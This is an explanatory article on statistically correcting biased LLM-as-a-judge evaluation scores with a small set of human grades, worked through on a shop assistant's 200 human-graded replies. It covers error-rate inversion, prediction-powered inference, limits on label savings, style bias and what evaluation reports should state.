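The support lead has graded 200 randomly chosen replies from the final version of the shop's assistant, and the judge has graded those 200 and another 2,000. Her grades are reliable but too few for a precise estimate, while the judge's many grades are biased. The developer can combine the two sets in two main ways. The first uses the judge's error rates to estimate the true pass rate. The second measures the judge's average error on the 200 shared replies and subtracts it from the judge's score on the larger set.

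### Working backwards from the error rates

With a true pass rate b, a true-positive rate p and a true-negative rate q, the expected proxy score is bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), as before. Rearranged, this is:

observed = b(p + q − 1) + (1 − q)

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (observed + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in p and q as well as in the observed score.

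These are the grades for the 200 shared replies:

| | Support lead passes | Support lead fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 134 | 30 | 164 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

So p is 134/140, or 95.7%, and q is 30/60, or 50%. The judge passes 82% of the other 2,000 replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.82 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.957 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.457, or 70%.

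### Removing the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, doesn't need p or q:

corrected score = judge's average on the new replies + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the shared replies

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The difference is −1 for the 30 replies that only the judge passed, +1 for the 6 that only the support lead passed, and 0 for the rest. The average is −24/200, or −12 points, and 82% minus 12 points is again 70%.

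This correction is unbiased for any judge, however bad, as long as the shared replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies as the rest. The judge's quality affects only the precision. With n shared replies and N new ones, the variance of the corrected score is:

variance = (variance of the judge's grades) / N + (variance of the human-minus-judge difference) / n

The first term is small here because N is 2,000. The second depends on how much the difference varies across replies. The 95% margin of error is 5.9 points, compared with 6.4 points from the support lead's 200 grades alone.

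A poor judge can make this margin wider than the one from human grades alone. The tuned version of the method avoids that by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's average on the new replies − judge's average on the shared replies)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's grades, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The weight that minimizes the estimate's variance is the covariance between human and judge grades, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's grades. Here that weight is 0.59, which reduces the margin to 5.4 points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 274 human grades to get the same margin.

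*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that inverting the error rates is the same formula with a weight of 1/(p + q − 1), which makes the methods easy to compare. The last column shows what each method would have estimated if the judge had passed 84% of the new replies instead of 82%.

| Method | Weight on the judge | 95% margin | Estimate if the judge passes 84% |
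|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 6.4 points | 70.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.59 | 5.4 points | 71.2% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 5.9 points | 72.0% |
| Error-rate inversion | 2.19 | 10.4 points | 74.4% |

All four methods give 70% in the original example only because the judge passed exactly 82% of both sets. Inversion has a wider margin than the human grades alone because it more than doubles any chance difference between the two sets. It also doesn't directly use the support lead's 70% pass rate on a random sample.

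Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than inversion, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes for calibration and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals from inversion were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to show much about which model people preferred, while the tuned method's were 27 to 30 points wide.

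Even the tuned method saved no human labels in that test. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula, those votes alone give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were poor, with p + q − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46. The correction did remove their bias, which in some cases was so large that the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate.

### Why high agreement does not secure a ranking

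Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show why scores need correction even when the judge agrees with people 90% of the time. Agreement depends on the judge's total number of errors, while bias depends on the difference between its false passes and false fails. In the shop's sample, the 30 false passes and 6 false fails make 36 errors, so agreement is 82% and the bias is 24 replies, or 12 points. If all 36 errors had been false passes, agreement would still be 82%, but the bias would be 18 points.

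A judge with agreement r can overrate or underrate a system by up to 1 − r. Because it may overrate one system and underrate another, agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the systems differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To be sure of ranking two models 2 points apart correctly, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

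One realistic situation comes close to this worst case. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the answer key. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while System B gets those 80 right and 15 more. A's 15 wrong answers are the same as the judge's, so A matches the key on 80 + 15 = 95 questions. B matches it on only 80 + 5 = 85. A system loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge was wrong, so among systems that get the judge's 80 right, the better one always scores lower.

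Dorner and colleagues prove this for any set of systems that answer correctly everything the judge does and more. Earlier research had found that better classifiers tend to get right most of what weaker ones get right. To illustrate the effect, Dorner and colleagues took a Claude Sonnet model's answers to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, created hypothetical better versions by correcting some of its mistakes, and graded them all against GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was 84% accurate, yet its answers badly distorted the ranking. In a test with only real models, they used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade the ten best models on a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was far from correct, though not fully reversed.

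High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. In another simulation, the judge gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. With enough questions, it ranked the models almost perfectly, because its errors didn't depend on which model it was grading.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

A correction based on human labels restores the right ranking if there is enough data, so the practical question is how many labels the judge saves. Dorner and colleagues measure this by how many times more human labels a developer would need to get the same precision without the judge. For tuned prediction-powered inference, the limit is:

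savings factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades on the same outputs. If ρ² is 0.5, the judge can at most double the value of each human label, and a tenfold increase would require a ρ² of 0.9. More judge grades can't raise this limit. In the shop's sample, ρ² is 0.30 and the limit is a factor of 1.42. Having the judge grade another 20,000 replies would reduce the margin only from 5.4 to 5.3 points.

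Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and random samples, no unbiased method that uses only the grades and not the content of the prompts can be more precise than the tuned method. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of any unbiased estimate.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its replies. Agreement is 82% and the bias is zero, but ρ is also zero, so the judge's grades don't help. The factor p + q − 1 is a better guide, because ρ² can't exceed it when it is positive. For the shop's judge it is 0.457, so the developer could have worked out that the savings factor was at most 1.84.

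The main theorem covers systems at least as good as the judge. If the judge's agreement with the ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

The reason lies in how much uncertainty about the human grade remains after the judge's verdict. Before the verdict, the variance of the human grade is b(1 − b). If, given the verdict, the human grade is "pass" with probability r, the remaining variance is r(1 − r). Someone who then guessed the grade at random, choosing "pass" with probability r, would be wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaged over verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore half the error rate of these guesses.

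Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, these guesses do too, so their error rate is at least 1 − b. The remaining variance is then at least (1 − b)/2. As a share of the original variance, that is:

[(1 − b)/2] / [b(1 − b)] = 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2

The verdict therefore removes at most half of the variance. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the judge catches all 100 but also wrongly fails 100 good ones. The judge's verdict is correct on 90% of outputs, the same as the system's pass rate. Half of the judge's fail verdicts are wrong, and the savings factor is at most 1.8.

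Dorner and colleagues often measured a savings factor well below two. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences with the majority of expert votes for six models. There, the factor came close to two in some cases but never reached it.

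To get more information from the judge, they also replaced its right-or-wrong verdicts with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer on MMLU. This consistently helped. The factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. When they split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude grading GPT-4, and in only one with Llama 3.1 405B grading GPT-4.

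Dorner and colleagues name several exceptions to the theorem. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, there may be enough data to train a specialised judge, or the graded system may be a weaker model used because it is cheap. In these cases, if the judge makes ε times as many errors as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε. Sampling more cleverly than at random may also help a little.

The shop is one of the exceptions, because its assistant runs on a small model and the judge can read the policy. The judge is wrong on 18% of replies and the assistant on 30%, so ε is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6 and the limit is 3.3. But the factor calculated from the actual grades is only 1.42, so the developer should calculate ρ² from a pilot sample rather than rely on the limit.

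Halving the amount of human grading is still useful. If two people each spend three minutes on every reply, a margin of error of 3 points takes about 90 hours of grading, which would fall to about 45. But a limit of two means that a judge can't replace most of the human grading when a laboratory tests a new model that is better than every available judge. The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any pair of judge and system.

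### What the savings cost

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports the cost of using a model's grades to help estimate how many of the top four results in a real product search are relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50 points, about the same as using 48 human-labelled queries. The grades cost $946, or about $50 for each additional human-labelled query they were equivalent to. Grades from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku cost $79 and were equivalent to 10 additional human-labelled queries.

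Most of that money was wasted, because 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. At the same price per query, Sonnet's grades for 3,000 queries would have cost about $47. Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judge grades to rank three versions of a production search engine that the judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate. An A/B test confirmed the ranking. This is one success at one company, but the test measured sales and clicks, which didn't depend on the judge.

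*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The shop's judge, at 0.30, falls in between. The developer has already paid for the judge's 2,000 grades, so it makes sense to use them, but improving the judge's prompt might help more than getting more grades.

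### What each correction assumes

Prediction-powered inference needs human grades for the system whose score it corrects. Suppose the developer improves the assistant so that 85% of replies are good, but reuses the support lead's grades of the old version. If p and q haven't changed, the judge now passes 88.9% of replies. The plain correction subtracts the old 12 points and gives 77%, and the tuned correction gives 74%. Inversion gives the correct 85%, because it requires only that the judge still pass good and bad replies at the same rates as before. Lee and colleagues chose inversion for this reason, despite its wider margins.

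Lee and colleagues also worked out when inversion is more precise than human grades alone, given unlimited judge grades. If half of the outputs are good and p and q are equal, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots reached the required accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models' answers.

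The assumption that p and q stay the same often fails. In the improved assistant example, the remaining mistakes may be subtler, so that q falls from 50% to 30%. The judge then passes 91.9% of replies, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 91.6% when the true figure is 85%. Using error rates measured on another system is risky for the same reason. The correction divides any mismatch by p + q − 1, so the resulting error is larger when the judge is weak.

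Fiedler shows how bad this can get. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
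| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that looked conclusive. The factor p + q − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true value. The method is unbiased only on average over random samples, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions may have caused the miss.

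Fiedler recommends checking whether p + q − 1 differs between the two systems before sharing error rates, but passing that check isn't enough. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in p + q − 1 was not statistically significant. Inversion with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

With very small samples, a single verdict from the judge can also change the corrected pass rate substantially. Suppose the support lead grades only 15 replies, passing 11 and failing 4. The judge passes 10 of the 11 good replies, fails 1 of the 4 bad ones, and passes 85% of all new replies. Inversion gives a pass rate of 63%. If the judge had failed 2 of the 4 bad replies, inversion would give 86%. Arawjo's software does not report any corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Even with 15, the human grades alone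 have a margin of about 23 points when the pass rate is 70%. If the correction made those grades as informative as 30, the margin would still be about 16 points.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for small samples that accepts a little bias to reduce variance. It estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. Estimating the rates separately for cases where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These best cases are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 43% more labels, which is useful, but 15 labels would still be too few for a proper evaluation.

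### When the bias is a matter of style

Some developers try to remove a judge's preference for a style, such as elaborate writing, without any human labels. They fit a statistical model to many pairwise verdicts, assuming that each verdict depends on how much the two answers differ in quality and in elaboration, and then subtract the estimated effect of elaboration. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) proves that the verdicts contain no information about how much of an answer's advantage comes from its quality and how much from the judge's preference. If elaborate answers keep winning, the judge may favour elaboration or those answers may be better, and both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts.

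The model still produces a number because it assumes that quality and style are unrelated. When that assumption is roughly true, the correction helps. With it, the rankings from five cheap, strongly biased judges identified 20 to 32 percentage points more of the truly best answers. When better answers really are more elaborate, the correction removes real quality from the score. It helped on LLMBar, where the worse answers are designed to look attractive, and hurt on two datasets that are more ordinary.

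A small set of trusted labels can show whether the correction improves the ranking. One can also give the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the style.

None of these corrections removes a preference that the judge shares with the human graders. If the support lead also passes a doubtful reply more readily when it has neat headings, her grades and the judge's contain the same error. Their grades don't differ on those replies, so prediction-powered inference leaves the error in place, and the judge's error rates look lower than they are. Lee and colleagues' correction treats human grades as the truth, as do the others based on human labels. The developer can test the support lead in the same way as the judge, by mixing plain and formatted versions of the same replies into her sample without telling her.

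The corrections also don't remove selection bias. They all use the average of the human grades, so the 200 human grades have to come from the holdout set and can't be ones that guided development.

### What a report should state

Publishing the four counts from the human check is more useful than publishing an agreement rate. From 134, 30, 6 and 30, a reader can calculate p, q, the bias, the agreement and ρ², and can redo the correction with a different method. A full report on the shop's assistant would contain the following:

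- The judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, what material it saw, and how the software turned its text into a pass or a fail.
- The judge's links to the assistant. These include a shared developer or model family and any role in writing the training data or the reference answers.
- What the judge did during development, such as filtering data, setting rewards or choosing between prompts, and how many versions the developer compared.
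- How the developer chose the 200 replies, who graded them, whether the graders could see the judge's verdicts, and how often the graders agreed with each other.
- The four counts, with p at 95.7% (95% interval 91% to 98%) and q at 50% (38% to 62%), and the number of missing verdicts.
- The raw score of 82% and the corrected score of 70%, with its interval of 64.6% to 75.4%, the name of the correction, and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers.

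A comparison of two systems needs each system's counts and an interval for the difference. If both systems answered the same questions, the calculation should keep the answers paired. According to Fiedler's checklist, the claim should be weaker when the error rates are poor or differ between the systems. Switching to whichever correction gives the most favourable result is another form of selection.

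A judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people, although researchers often cite high agreement to justify using them. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems was highest when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores contain little random error, so a small bias is enough to produce a statistically significant result.

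Official guidance is still developing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to give confidence intervals and reduce the errors of model judges, but such guidelines often leave the choice of method to the reader. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models to show how to estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely. Its three benchmarks have answer keys, so it doesn't address a judge's errors. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, refers evaluators of AI agents to the NIST draft for more detail.

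### Reading a claim that leaves these out

Leaving out this information is common and doesn't suggest dishonesty. In the survey by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, most papers that used a model judge did not explicitly compare it with people. A reader can still work out how much a missing figure could matter.

If a paper reports the raw score and the agreement rate r, the true score lies within 1 − r of the raw score, apart from sampling error. For the shop, both are 82%, so the true score is between 64% and 100%. This range holds only if the researchers measured agreement on the system being scored, and many measure it on other models' outputs.

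If a paper gives only raw scores, the reader can ask how much the judge's error rates would have to change to explain the result. Suppose a new prompt raises the shop's raw score from 82% to 86%. If the judge's error rates stayed constant, the real improvement is almost 9 points. But if its true-negative rate fell from 50% to 37%, there was no improvement. A drop of that size is plausible when a developer has picked the new prompt by the judge's scores, and less so when the judge played no part in development. A gap of 60 points between two systems is much harder to attribute to judge error, because the judge's bias would have to differ by 60 points between them.

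If a paper doesn't mention whether the judge also guided development, the reader should treat the result as a development score. Statistics can't show whether tuning to the judge inflated the score, because a raw score of 82% looks the same either way. A reviewer with access to the outputs can check by grading 100 of them by hand, chosen at random, which takes about five hours at three minutes each. The margin of error would be about 9 points, which gives roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an error as large as the 12 points in the shop's raw score.
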